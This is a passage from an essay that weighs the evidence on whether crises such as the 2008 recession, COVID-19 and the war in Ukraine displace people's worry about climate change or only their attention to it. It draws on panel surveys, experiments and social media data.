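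Other findings make motivated reasoning look less likely, at least as a reaction to a particular policy. In October 2009, 55% of Americans told Pew that they had heard nothing at all about "cap and trade", the plan before Congress to limit emissions and make companies pay for them. Half favored such limits even if energy prices rose, and 39% opposed them. It is unlikely that most of the new doubters were reacting to this bill, though people can resent the cost of climate policy in general without knowing about a particular bill.

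Poortinga and colleagues interviewed 1,822 people in Britain in early 2010 and found that climate skeptics were generally less sure of their views than people who accepted climate change. We might expect such weakly held doubt from people who had merely stopped feeling alarmed, but also from people repeating something they had recently heard from a politician.

Kahn later gave an explanation closer to displaced attention. "It's not that a recession causes people to become climate deniers," he told Aton, adding that people get distracted from long-term issues. This fits his search data but doesn't explain the fall in belief.

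### Leaked emails, cold weather and politicians

In November 2009, someone published a large collection of emails taken from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Skeptics said the emails showed scientists manipulating evidence, and the affair became known as "Climategate". In *Climategate, Public Opinion, and The Loss of Trust*, Leiserowitz and colleagues examined the scandal as a cause of falling public belief in climate change, along with the poor economy, a new administration and Congress, shrinking media coverage and abnormal winter weather.

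The leaked emails cannot explain the fall in Pew's polls, because Pew finished its interviews on October 4, 2009, more than a month before the leak. They could explain part of what later surveys found. Kahn and Kotchen's second national survey ran from December 24 to January 3, just after the leak and a failed climate summit in Copenhagen, so their estimate for unemployment may include the effect of both. The emails could also have affected Gallup's 2010 result and the British interviews by Poortinga and colleagues. However, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Public interest in climate change declining, but unaffected by recent scandals* reports that a study by Anderegg found a decline in public interest that the scandal had not affected.

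The order of events also weakens the economic explanation. In Pew's polls, the share of respondents who said there was solid evidence of warming had already fallen from 77% in January 2007 to 71% in April 2008, when unemployment was still about 5%. Among Republicans it fell from 62% in 2007 to 49% in April 2008, and then to 35% in October 2009, so nearly half of the Republican decline came before the financial crisis reached its height. Kahn and Kotchen also found that the number of stories about global warming in five major American newspapers trended downward from the beginning of 2007.

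Part of the fall may have been a return to normal after an unusual peak. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* appeared in 2006, and the United Nations' panel of climate scientists called the evidence of warming "unequivocal" in 2007. *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S.* describes the considerable attention both received. Interest that high would probably have faded even without a recession.

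Another possible explanation is the weather, since 2008 was an unusually cool year worldwide. Ipsos found that belief in warming had fallen mostly among people who did not trust climate scientists, who were also especially aware of the cool year. People who distrust the experts would plausibly rely more on recent temperatures, but it is much less clear why a recession would reduce worry mainly among them.

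Politicians were changing their message too. In 2008, the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, supported action on climate change. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger told Aton that by the end of 2009, Republicans were calling Climategate proof of a hoax. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, recounts how Senator James Inhofe encouraged his grandchildren to build an igloo during the Washington snowstorms of February 2010 and call it Al Gore's new home. But the Climategate attacks and the igloo came after the fall that Pew recorded. The change in politicians' message can explain that fall only if it had already happened by the summer of 2009, or earlier still for Republican voters.

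Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins compared several of these explanations in 2012, using 74 surveys to build a quarterly index of American concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010. Cues from politicians and economic conditions had the largest effects. Media coverage also had an effect, but it largely followed political cues and the economy. Extreme weather had no effect. The study therefore supports a role for the economy, although researchers often cite it for its findings on political cues. The index has only 36 quarterly values, which is very few for separating the effects of causes that rose and fell together.

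### Following people through the recession

Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz avoided many of these problems by surveying the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011. If the recession displaced concern about the climate, that concern should have fallen most among the people the recession hurt most.

Aton reports that belief that climate change was happening and the priority people gave to climate policy did not fall significantly more where state or local unemployment had risen or home prices had dropped, or among people who said the recession had affected them personally. Changes in people's climate beliefs were instead strongly correlated with changes in their congressional representative's environmental voting record, according to *Public opinion on climate change driven by political cues rather than economics*, from the National Caucus of Environmental Legislators (NCEL).

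That correlation does not prove that voters followed their politicians. The elections of November 2010 fell between the two surveys, and Republicans gained more than 60 seats in the House of Representatives. A district whose voters were already turning against climate policy could well have elected a representative who voted against it. The finding about the economy would stand even if the political explanation were wrong.

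The panel study also has limits. The first interviews took place in October 2008, weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, so some concern may already have been displaced. The study would also have missed any fall in concern in 2009 that had reversed by 2011. Fewer than half of the people who completed the 2008 survey took part in 2011, although Mildenberger and Leiserowitz found that this did not change their results. Like Pew, they did not measure worry itself.

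Meyer (2022) used a later panel survey and reached a different answer in *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action?* When local unemployment rose by one percentage point, people in the labor force became three to five points less likely to believe that climate change was real and required action. According to *Do opinions regarding climate change adjust to economic conditions?* (2021), a press release about the research, the economy meaningfully affected only the views of people in the labor force. An analysis that combines workers with retired people and students could therefore miss this large effect.

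Meyer's panel covers the period after the recession, so it did not follow anyone through the decline in concern in 2008 and 2009. The question also combined a belief about the climate with a view about policy. A worker who accepts that warming is real but thinks the country can't afford to deal with it this year would count as having lost belief. The effect was concentrated among workers, which could be because fear of losing a job displaced worry about the climate, or because people who stood to lose from climate policy persuaded themselves it wasn't needed. Meyer's result is good evidence that a bad local economy can change individuals' opinions, but much weaker evidence that it does so by using up their worry.

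Most comparable studies reach the same conclusion as Mildenberger and Leiserowitz. Beiser-McGrath notes in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* that research on economic conditions and climate concern has produced contradictory results, but that studies measuring change within individuals typically find no effect.

The recession may still have lowered nearly everyone's concern about climate change by a similar amount. In early 2009, even people with secure jobs in prosperous towns saw the news about banks and layoffs, and many were surely worried. Comparing people hurt more by the recession with those hurt less cannot detect an effect that both groups shared. National averages would include such an effect, but they also reflect the cool weather, the change of government and everything else that affected the whole country at once. The 2020 recession offers a rough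 check. American unemployment rose higher than it had after the 2008 crisis, yet Climate Advocacy Lab reports that nearly every measure of climate concern in one survey series had risen since 2018.

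## Whether a new crisis lowers or raises people's other worries

The COVID-19 pandemic was a better test of the finite pool of worry than the 2008 recession. It spread within weeks and frightened people almost everywhere. It also had no obvious connection with climate policy, so motivated reasoning was less likely to explain any fall in climate concern. Researchers in several countries had surveyed large panels about climate change shortly before it began, so they could survey the same people again.

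In *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*, Bosetti, Weber, Matthew Sisco and others wrote that there was no conclusive evidence for the hypothesis, although Weber had been proposing it since the 1990s. They used the pandemic to test worry and attention separately.

The pandemic might also have raised people's other worries. This would be generalization, the opposite of displacement. Psychologists had evidence for something like it long before anyone wrote about a finite pool of worry.

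### How one fear could raise others

In 1983 the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people a short newspaper story about a tragic event and then asked them to estimate how often various bad things happen. The story raised their estimates for a wide range of risks, even bankruptcy and divorce. An account of a fatal stabbing raised estimates of homicide no more than it raised estimates for unrelated dangers such as natural hazards. A happy story lowered estimates across the board by a similar amount.

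Since similarity made no difference, the stories probably worked by changing people's mood. A gloomy mood makes the whole world seem more dangerous. But people were estimating frequencies, and someone can raise their estimate of how many people floods kill without worrying more about floods. Moods also pass, so an effect that appears minutes after someone reads a newspaper story may be weak evidence of how a pandemic that lasts for years affects other worries.

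Other theories predict a more lasting effect. Błaszczyk and Dyczek draw on the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that living through one danger created by society can make people more aware of others. They also cite the psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman's view that severe trauma destroys the basic belief that the world is safe, predictable and under control. A person who has lost that belief may become more alert to threats in general. Someone who has watched a city's power and water fail in a war may also find it easier to imagine a heat wave or a flood causing the same failures.

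These accounts differ about who should become more worried and for how long. If mood is responsible, even a mild scare should briefly raise most worries. If the cause is a loss of basic beliefs about safety, only people the crisis hit hard should become more worried, and their worry should last much longer.

The people a crisis frightens most should show the largest drop in other worries if worry is finite (displacement), and the largest rise if fear spreads from one threat to others (generalization). The most useful evidence would therefore show whether the change in a person's climate worry depends on how much that person feared the virus.

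### The same people before and during the pandemic

Evensen and colleagues surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and surveyed 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. The average answer did not change significantly on three of the four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a 5-point scale. That is about 0.09 standard deviations, a change so small that only a large survey can detect it.

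People's beliefs about the climate moved slightly in the other direction. They became more convinced that climate change was happening (up 0.07) and less likely to say that claims about human influence were exaggerated (down 0.13). These changes are also tiny, but they run opposite to the fall in belief after 2008 and don't fit the idea that displaced worry turns into doubt.

In June 2020 Evensen and colleagues also asked whether climate change or COVID-19 was the bigger threat to the future. For the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. For Europe the split was 45% to 40%, and for the United Kingdom it was 42% to 43%.

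The study has two main weaknesses. First, it measured how serious people thought climate change was, not how much they worried about it. Evensen and colleagues recommended that future studies use measures closer to emotion. Second, events in the 14 months between the surveys, including school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires, could have raised concern before the pandemic lowered it again. Evensen and colleagues asked people whether they had heard about each of six climate-related events, and found no significant correlation between having heard about any of them and a change in how serious people thought climate change was. That makes a hidden fall less likely, though so many people had probably heard about the wildfires that few were left for comparison.

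Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, analyzed how 7,998 people in Norway answered the question "How worried are you about climate change?" in surveys from January 2020, before the country's first detected COVID-19 case, and January 2021. Worry fell slightly but significantly. The average among all respondents, including those who answered only one survey, went from 3.48 to 3.39 on a 5-point scale.

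Climate worry fell among people born before 1980, who were at greater risk of severe illness, and did not change significantly among younger people. This pattern is weaker evidence of displacement than it first appears, because the younger people were about as worried about the virus as most of the older groups were. A difference in worry about the virus therefore can't explain why only the older groups worried less about the climate.

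In January 2021, 2,065 members of the panel also said how much they worried about catching the virus and about a family member catching it. Hardly anyone in Norway can have been worrying much about the virus in January 2020, so a person's worry about it a year later is roughly how much that worry had risen. If worry about infection had displaced worry about the climate, the people most worried about infection should have shown the largest falls in climate worry. But neither worry about infection correlated significantly with the change in climate worry.

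Gregersen and colleagues point out that their respondents were not very worried about catching the virus, so the pandemic may have used up little worry in Norway, where deaths remained low. People may also have become numb to the threat by January 2021, after several waves of infection. The questions covered only infection, so they would not have measured the worry of a waiter who had lost a job in the lockdown but was not afraid of the disease.

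The Spanish evidence answers some of these objections, because the first wave killed far more people in Spain than in Norway. Drews, Savin and colleagues (2022), in *Climate concern and policy acceptance before and after COVID-19*, questioned 1,172 people before and after that wave. Concern about climate change fell on average, but the change was no different among people who had bad health experiences or suffered economically. So concern fell somewhat in Spain, as in Norway, but not in the pattern we would expect if each person's new troubles had pushed out the old worry.

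As with the 2008 recession, these comparisons would miss any displacement that affected everyone equally. But the falls could have other causes. Climate protests had drawn huge crowds in 2019, and some of the concern they aroused would probably have faded in 2020 even without the pandemic. Gregersen and colleagues cite later surveys in which climate worry reached a record high in several countries, including Norway, in the second half of 2021, before the pandemic was over.

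A second British panel, the British Election Study, measured how much priority people gave the environment. Beiser-McGrath compared nearly 66,000 answers from November 2019 and June 2020. The share naming climate change or the environment as the country's most important issue fell by about 0.8 percentage points. On a scale from 0 (put economic growth first) to 10 (put the environment first), people moved 0.26 points toward growth.

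| Panel | What the question measured | Average change | Relation to worry or hardship in the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, April 2019 to June 2020 (Evensen and colleagues) | Seriousness | None on three questions, a very small fall on one | Not reported |
| Norway, January 2020 to January 2021 (Gregersen and colleagues) | Worry | Small fall | None with worry about infection |
| Spain, before and after the first wave (Drews and colleagues) | Concern | Fall | None with health or economic hardship |
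| UK, November 2019 to June 2020 (Beiser-McGrath) | Priority | Fall | On the growth scale, a strong shift among people newly worried about living costs |

Only Beiser-McGrath found that a person's own circumstances mattered. People who had not been concerned about living costs before the pandemic but then became very concerned moved strongly toward putting growth first. People who were unemployed before the pandemic and stayed unemployed moved toward putting the environment first. Beiser-McGrath suggests that the people who changed were trying to hold on to what they had. But the scale makes people trade growth against the environment, so a shift toward growth need not mean less worry about the environment. When people were asked to name the most important issue, the share naming the environment fell by about the same amount whether or not they feared for their living costs.

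In June 2020, people in Britain gave climate change a lower priority than they had in November 2019, but rated it about as serious as they had in April 2019. We would expect this if a crisis lowers the priority of other problems without making people think they are less serious. The different starting dates may explain part of the contrast. Several of the largest climate protests took place between April and November 2019, so Beiser-McGrath's panel probably started with a higher level of concern, which left more room for a decline.

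### National averages in Europe and Japan

Surveys that question different people each time give a more mixed picture. In *Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues (2024) found that concern about climate change rose strongly across 28 European countries between 2016 and 2021. It rose slightly between 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. The rises were largest in countries where concern had been low.

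If the pandemic had drained a fixed pool of worry, concern about climate change should have fallen. But most of the rise since 2016 could have come before the virus, because that period includes the whole growth of the school strike movement. The change from 2020 to 2021 is more relevant, but it is slight, and it mostly shows what happened as the pandemic went on rather than when it began.

The Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 came between two rounds of a survey of about 27,000 people in the European Union. *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Stefkovics, 2025) compares the round from January 2022 with one from that autumn. Fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 countries, stayed level in eight and fell in none.

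That rise can't be attributed to the war, because the summer of 2022 was also Europe's hottest on record at the time, with severe drought, which gave people an obvious reason to fear climate change. Fear rose slightly less in countries closer to the fighting, and Stefkovics suggests that this was because the war put them at greater risk. This difference is slight evidence for displacement, from a study that could easily be cited against it. But the worst of the heat was in western and southern Europe, far from Ukraine, which could also explain the difference.

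The Japanese evidence favors the finite pool hypothesis more clearly. Kazuya Nakayachi and colleagues studied public anxiety after the March 2011 earthquake and the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Gregersen and colleagues report that greater anxiety about hazards such as a nuclear accident came with less anxiety about global warming and about seemingly unrelated hazards, such as chemicals in food. A limit on worry would explain the lower anxiety about food chemicals, and it is hard to see why a nuclear accident would give anyone a motive to play them down.

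Even so, the nuclear accident was bound to change how people judged other dangers. A food additive that worried someone in 2010 might have seemed trivial after months of news about radioactive contamination, because the person now had something much worse to compare it with. This would look the same as displacement on a questionnaire, even if the person was nowhere near the limit of their capacity for worry.

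*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* also fits the hypothesis. It compared a survey from 2018 and 2019 with one from 2022 and found that people in the later survey saw less risk to their health from air pollution. However, interviewers conducted the first survey face to face, while people took the second online, and this difference can change how people answer. The researchers reweighted the answers to try to correct for this, and they describe the result as a shift that came with the pandemic, without insisting that the pandemic caused it.

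Zhang and Liu's *The Effect of Coronavirus Exposure on CEO Perceptions of Climate Change* (2022) seems to show strong generalization but is best left aside. It reports that 605 company heads in Wuhan, where the pandemic began, saw much more risk in climate change by April 2020 than they had the previous October. But the average for the survey between those dates is 3.898 in the text and 3.633 in the table, and the paper says that most of these executives had left the city for "semester breaks" and the Lunar New Year.

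### Why a single survey can't show that fear spreads

Much of the evidence for generalization compares frightened people with calmer people at a single point in time. *Fear of COVID-19 reinforces climate change beliefs* (2022) used an autumn 2020 survey of people in the European Union and the United Kingdom. People who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more concerned about climate change, more aware of it and more likely to expect it to do harm. The relationship was more robust among less educated people. The word "reinforces" in the title implies that one fear strengthened the other, but a single survey cannot show that.

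The most striking result of this kind comes from Ukraine. In September and October 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale invasion, interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in areas under government control. They asked how much the outbreak of war had affected each person's life, from 0 (not at all) to 10 ("my life changed completely"). More than half answered 10. They also asked how worried people were about personally experiencing bad weather related to climate change in the next three years. The figures reported by Błaszczyk and Dyczek give these shares:

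| Effect of the war on the person's life | Number of people | Low climate worry | High climate worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 444 | 38% | 44% |
| 6 to 9 | 518 | 42% | 40% |
| 10 | 1,052 | 26% | 56% |

People whose lives the war had changed completely were the most worried about the climate, although they should have been the least worried if the war had used up people's worry. After adjusting for sex, age, region and whether people lived in a town, Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that this group's odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times those of people whose lives the war had affected least. The shares who were very worried were 56% and 44%, a clear difference but a much smaller one than a reader might infer from the odds ratio.

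Błaszczyk and Dyczek interpret the result as generalization with a threshold. In their view, only the most severe experiences of war raised climate worry because milder ones do not shake a person's beliefs about safety.

A simpler explanation is that people who worry more about everything may have reported both a greater effect of the war and more worry about the weather. This pattern could have appeared even if the war had lowered everyone's climate worry. Ruling this out would require data on how worried people were before the war, which Błaszczyk and Dyczek acknowledge they did not have.

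The Norwegian panel shows this problem. In January 2021, people who worried more about a family member catching the virus also tended to worry more about climate change, with a correlation of about 0.2. On its own, that survey would have looked like a small Norwegian version of the European result. But worry about the virus in 2021 was correlated about equally strongly with climate worry in January 2020, before the virus had reached Norway and could have affected it. The correlation between worry about the virus and the *change* in climate worry was only 0.03. Most of the relationship therefore seems to come from a general tendency to worry, an explanation Gregersen and colleagues also suggest.

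The same figures are evidence against one defense of the finite pool hypothesis. Gregersen and colleagues raise the possibility that people who were already very worried about the climate had little capacity left to worry about the pandemic. If so, those people should have worried less than others about the virus, but they tended to worry slightly more.

A general tendency to worry may not fully explain the result in Ukraine, where the war was far more severe than the pandemic was in Norway. But other details of the survey also make generalization doubtful. The question was about personally suffering from bad weather within three years, and a storm or a cold winter really is more dangerous than before for a family with a damaged roof and no reliable heating. Such a family may worry more because the threat has grown, without fear having spread from the war to the weather. People may also have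 been thinking of environmental damage from the war, such as the flooding of a large area of the south after the Kakhovka dam burst in June 2023. Błaszczyk and Dyczek leave open whether they separated such damage from climate change.

The regional figures don't fit generalization well either. High climate worry was least common in the east, at 40%, compared with about 50% in each other region. The east had seen some of the heaviest fighting, so if war raised climate worry, we might expect high worry to be most common there. Błaszczyk and Dyczek attribute the gap to historical, cultural and economic differences, and note that within regions the people most affected by the war were still more worried. They may be right, but the regional comparison is hard to dismiss, because temperament affects where people live much less than it affects how much they say the war has changed their lives.

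### Experiments on support for climate policy

Experiments avoid the problem of anxious people by assigning participants at random. In April 2020, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues randomly gave 3,203 American internet users a short survey about either climate change or the coronavirus (*Credible Threat*, 2020). For 800 of them, the last question was which of six kinds of research the government should fund, and they could choose as many as they liked. Three kinds were about pandemics, such as vaccine research, and three were about the climate, such as renewable energy research.

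| | After questions about climate change | After questions about the coronavirus |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of climate projects supported, out of 3 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Average number of pandemic projects supported, out of 3 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| Share supporting no climate project | 41% | 64% |

Answering a few questions about one threat or the other changed which research people wanted to fund. Bostrom and colleagues took this as support for a limited "worry budget". But no group answered questions about something neutral. If people who had just answered questions about gardening would also have supported 0.61 climate projects on average, as the coronavirus group did, then the coronavirus questions displaced nothing, and the whole difference arose because the climate questions reminded people of the climate.

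Within each survey, people who supported more pandemic research also tended to support more climate research, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for their politics. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "crowding-in" effect that could explain this, in which someone who concludes that a pandemic needs a strong government response may conclude the same about climate change. The correlation could equally arise because some people like government research in general and others don't.

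The results of two European experiments appear to conflict on whether other crises lower support for climate policy. According to Błaszczyk and Dyczek, a team led by Philipp Genschel found that people supported climate policies less when a message mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression. Adrian Rinscheid and Sebastian Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

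The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Genschel's team compared these messages with messages about the climate alone, so its result leaves open the same question as the American one. A message about the climate alone may raise support, and adding a war may weaken that effect. The two teams also measured different things, and people could easily remain willing to support climate action in general after a reminder of the war even though support for particular policies fell.

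Support for a policy is an unreliable guide to worry. A voter can accept that a government buying vaccines or tanks has less money for wind farms, and still be as worried about the climate as before. A drop in that voter's support for climate policy would reflect a limit on public money, so the experiment would not have detected a limit on worry. In the Spanish panel, Drews and colleagues found that concern about climate change fell during the first wave of the pandemic, yet people became more willing to accept most climate policies. The only sign of the trade-off that politicians fear was that unemployment was associated with lower acceptance of some policies.

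### Whether climate change has become a settled worry

Evensen and colleagues suggested that in the decade after the financial crisis, climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, so new crises no longer push it out. Attitudes do tend to become more stable as people grow familiar with a subject. They did not conclude that the finite pool doesn't exist. If they are right, the hypothesis was correct about 2008 and may still be correct about newer worries such as AI catastrophe, which most people have only recently begun to think about.

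If climate change is a settled worry, concern about it should not change much in either direction. But in the European surveys, concern rose strongly between 2016 and 2021, and fear rose again in most of the European Union within a few months in 2022. A defender can reply that concern rose most where it had been low, so it had not yet settled in those countries. That is reasonable, but the settled-worry explanation then covers only countries where concern was already high, and its defenders have to specify in advance which countries those are.

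We would also expect climate worry to be most stable among people who have known about climate change longest. In Norway, however, it fell among people born before 1980 and held steady among younger people. Perhaps stability depends on having grown up with climate change rather than on how many years a person has known about it, but adding that explanation after seeing the results makes the idea harder to test.

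The British Election Study results also pose a problem for the reply. They come from the same country and month as the results that prompted the reply, and they show that climate change did lose priority. The people most likely to stop naming it as the most important issue were on the political left, where commitment to climate policy is usually strongest. This is surely partly because few people on the right had named it to begin with, so few of them could stop. Still, a worry that drops off the top of someone's list in a crisis is hardly a permanent part of their pool in any sense that matters to a politician. A defender of Evensen and colleagues would have to argue that the worry is stable but its rank is not, which may well be true.

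The reply also assumes that climate worry used to be easy to displace, but the evidence for this is weak. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz found that belief in climate change and the priority given to it did not fall significantly more among Americans hurt by the 2008 recession than among other Americans. This result resembles those from Norway and Spain, even though it comes from before climate change is supposed to have become settled. If individuals did not behave as the hypothesis predicts in either period, there is no change between the periods to explain.

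Finally, making climate worry a permanent member of the pool does not enlarge the pool. If climate worry keeps its place when a pandemic arrives, a person whose pool is full has to give up more of their other worries than if climate worry could fall. The reply therefore supports the hypothesis only if those other worries fell, and most of the pandemic studies did not cover them. Gallup did, and found in 2021 that Americans worried more on average about the problems on its list than they had before the pandemic.

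## Whether crises displace attention in the news and online

Space in the news and people's time are limited, but nobody has found such an obvious limit on worry. We should therefore expect a crisis to push other threats out of the news more reliably than it lowers people's worry about them, and this is roughly what happened in 2020. People posted and shared much less about climate change during the pandemic, while the panel surveys found at most small falls in how serious or worrying respondents thought it was.

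### Why attention runs short

In an influential 1988 account, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource for which social problems and their advocates compete in "public arenas" such as newspapers, courts and legislatures. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of problems it can deal with at once. For example, Maratea writes in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* that a newspaper is limited by column space, a congressional committee by the number of hearings it can hold, and a private foundation by the money it is free to spend.

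There are more problems than public arenas can hold, so a problem's place in the news depends on how well it competes as well as on how bad it is. Hilgartner and Bosk thought a problem did better if its advocates could present it dramatically, keep finding new angles on it and win the backing of powerful interests. A new war is dramatic and novel from the first day, but advocates for a slow-moving threat have to keep dramatizing it to hold its place in the news, which is difficult because audiences tire of hearing the same warning.

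In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu (1992) gave figures for some of these limits. An American network newscast had about 22 minutes excluding commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories. The front page of *The New York Times* usually had seven or eight. Cable channels were already adding hours of news, and the internet has since removed most of the limits on space.

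When blogs were new, Maratea argued that the internet might have an infinite carrying capacity but did not give audiences any more time. Nearly 90% of blogs received fewer than 100 hits a day, while a handful received more than 100,000. The time people have for news is fixed only in the short run, since they can read more news in a crisis by giving up something else.

Zhu considered the audience the most basic limit. When surveys let people name any number of important issues, people named at most four or five on average. That number may reflect how long people are willing to take on a survey as much as how many issues they can keep in mind.

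Hilgartner and Bosk also proposed an emotional limit. They argued that people attend first to problems that affect them directly, after which "there may be very little surplus compassion left over" for other problems. This idea is close to the finite pool of worry and predates Weber's chapter by a decade. It is also the least secure part of their argument, because compassion is harder to measure than the length of a newscast.

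### War, deficit and recession

Zhu turned the competition between issues into an equation. It describes how the share of people who name an issue as the country's most important problem changes from one week to the next:

Δ*P* = *b* Σ(*M* × *Qᵢ*) − *c* Σ(*Nᵢ* × *P*)

If the issue is the federal budget deficit, *P* is the share of people who named the deficit the week before, and *M* is the amount of news about it that week. For each rival issue *i*, such as a war, *Qᵢ* is the share who named the rival and *Nᵢ* is the amount of news about it. The first sum represents people who switch to the deficit from other issues because of news about the deficit, and the second represents people who switch away from it because of other news. The constants *b* and *c* set the strength of the two effects.

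Because of the multiplication, news about the deficit can draw people away from the war only if they currently name the war, so the same story draws more people when more of them name the rival issue. If issues do compete in this way, news about any issue should draw people away from every other.

Zhu tested this on the deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession, using 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. The news data came from the front page of *The New York Times* and the evening newscasts of the three main networks, and the opinion data came from 16 national polls. The results for each pair of issues were:

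| News about | People naming the deficit | People naming the war | People naming the recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deficit | – | Drew them away | Added to them |
| The war | Drew them away | – | Added to them |
| The recession | No significant effect | No significant effect | – |

War news drew people away from the U.S. budget deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and again as the American-led military buildup intensified. In between, deficit news drew people away from the war when the federal government shut down in October.

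The theory's prediction did not hold for the recession. News about the war or the deficit made more people name the recession, probably because, as Zhu points out, reporters covering those stories often speculated about the damage to the economy. A crisis can therefore draw attention to another problem if journalists connect the two.

Zhu concluded that competition was the norm, since four of the six effects were in the predicted direction. But only four of the six were statistically significant, two in each direction. The weekly opinion figures were also less reliable than they appear, because Zhu had only 16 polls for the 48 weeks and filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between polls.

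The polls also asked people to prioritize issues, so the issues had to compete even if people's attention was not scarce. Zhu acknowledged that the averages might not describe individuals and called for a test with individual data.

### Climate change on Twitter and Facebook in 2020

Online posts measure attention more directly than polls about priorities, and people don't have to choose a single topic to post about. Three teams counted posts about climate change before and during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues collected almost 124 million location-tagged tweets from the United Kingdom. Spisak, State and colleagues used data on every link that Americans shared on Facebook in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (2022). Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh analyzed nearly 19 million tweets in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022).

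| Measure | Before | During the pandemic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of UK tweets containing "climate" (Evensen and colleagues) | 0.145%, March 2019 to February 2020 | 0.064%, March to August 2020 | −56% |
| Median daily share of US Facebook links about climate change (Spisak and colleagues) | 0.25%, August 2019 to March 23, 2020 | 0.05%, March 24 to August 8, 2020 | −80% |
| Tweets mentioning "climate change" (Smirnov and Hsieh) | 8 million in 2019 | 5.6 million in 2020 | −30% |

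A topic's share of posts can fall without displacement. If people post about the climate as much as before and also write millions of posts about a virus, the climate's share falls even though the number of climate posts is unchanged. This dilution would not be evidence for or against a limit on attention.

The British figures fell much too far for dilution to explain. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5% of the total from March to August 2020. If people had added those tweets without changing what else they posted, the share containing "climate" would have fallen only from 0.145% to about 0.143%.

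Counting that word misses many tweets about the pandemic, such as those that mention only "coronavirus" or "lockdown". But even if pandemic talk had filled 20% of an otherwise unchanged stream, dilution alone would have reduced the climate's share only to 0.116%, whereas the actual share was 0.064%. Pandemic talk would have had to fill about 56% of the stream for dilution to explain the whole drop. The time of year cannot explain the drop either, because the highest month after the pandemic began (0.085%) was below the lowest month before it (0.104%).

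Spisak and colleagues counted climate links as well as measuring their share, and the number also fell sharply in the spring of 2020. The share fell by a similar proportion across the country, from 0.37% to 0.07% in the West and from 0.21% to 0.04% in the South. On Twitter, the total number of climate tweets fell even though more people were using the site. So people posted less about the climate, rather than just posting more about other things.

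### Why people posted less

It is harder to show that the pandemic caused this decline by using up people's attention, partly because attention to the climate, like concern about it, may already have been fading from its 2019 peak. After the activist Greta Thunberg spoke at the United Nations that September, web searches for "climate change" rose within days to levels not seen in years, according to ENN's *Waning Attention to Climate Change Amid Pandemic Could Have Lasting Effects*. By the summer of 2020, searches on environmental issues had fallen sharply.

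The pandemic also stopped many of the events that had put the climate in the news. School strikers could no longer gather in large numbers, and governments postponed the UN climate summit planned for November 2020 by a year. Journalists then had less to report and their readers had less to share. The pandemic could therefore have caused the fall by reducing the supply of climate news rather than by using up people's attention.

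The daily Twitter data are stronger evidence against the first of these objections than against the second. Smirnov and Hsieh found fewer climate tweets on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, after controlling for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. A long decline from the 2019 peak would be less likely to produce that pattern. Dunaief, in *D. None of the Above*, puts the effect at about 3,308 fewer climate tweets for every thousand new American deaths.

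About 350,000 Americans died of COVID-19 in 2020. By that estimate, even if the whole relationship is causal, the deaths account for about 1.2 million missing tweets, half of the actual fall of 2.4 million. Other causes could explain the rest. Smirnov and Hsieh's result for 2021 is stronger in one respect, because the number of tweets fell again, to 5.3 million, even though traditional media covered the climate more that year. A shortage of news stories therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

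Facebook activity provides evidence against a strict limit on attention. In the autumn of 2020, Americans briefly went back to sharing climate links in large numbers, even though the pandemic was getting worse and a presidential election was under way. Spisak and colleagues attribute the rebound to record wildfires, heat waves and drought. It was largest in the West, where many of the fires were. Apparently people could still pay some attention to the climate when something dramatic happened. Sharing then fell back to its earlier low level, as we would expect if a problem stays in public view only while dramatic events continue.

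### Attention and worry in one study

Most of these comparisons use one study to measure attention and another to measure worry. Bosetti and Weber, with Matthew Sisco and others, measured both in the United States, Italy and China. They asked people how much attention they paid to several threats and how much they worried about them, and tracked the same threats on Twitter and in the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The result also held in a large panel of Americans.

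There may be a finite pool of attention, they concluded, but there is "limited evidence" for a finite pool of worry, Weber's own hypothesis.

The poster *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) reports early results based on daily data from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, including about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. On days when COVID-19 received more attention, climate change and terrorism received less, both on Twitter and in the news, while the economy and unemployment received more.

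As in Zhu's result for the recession, the crisis drew attention away from problems that had little to do with it and toward the economic damage it was causing. "Finite" therefore only partly describes public attention, because attention to related problems can rise together while attention to the rest falls.

When COVID-19 cases were higher, people reported more worry about climate change and terrorism, not less. People whose worry about the virus had risen more also tended to be more worried about the climate. Sisco and colleagues concluded on the poster that "worry begets worry", but in the published abstract they claimed only that worry about the climate did not fall.

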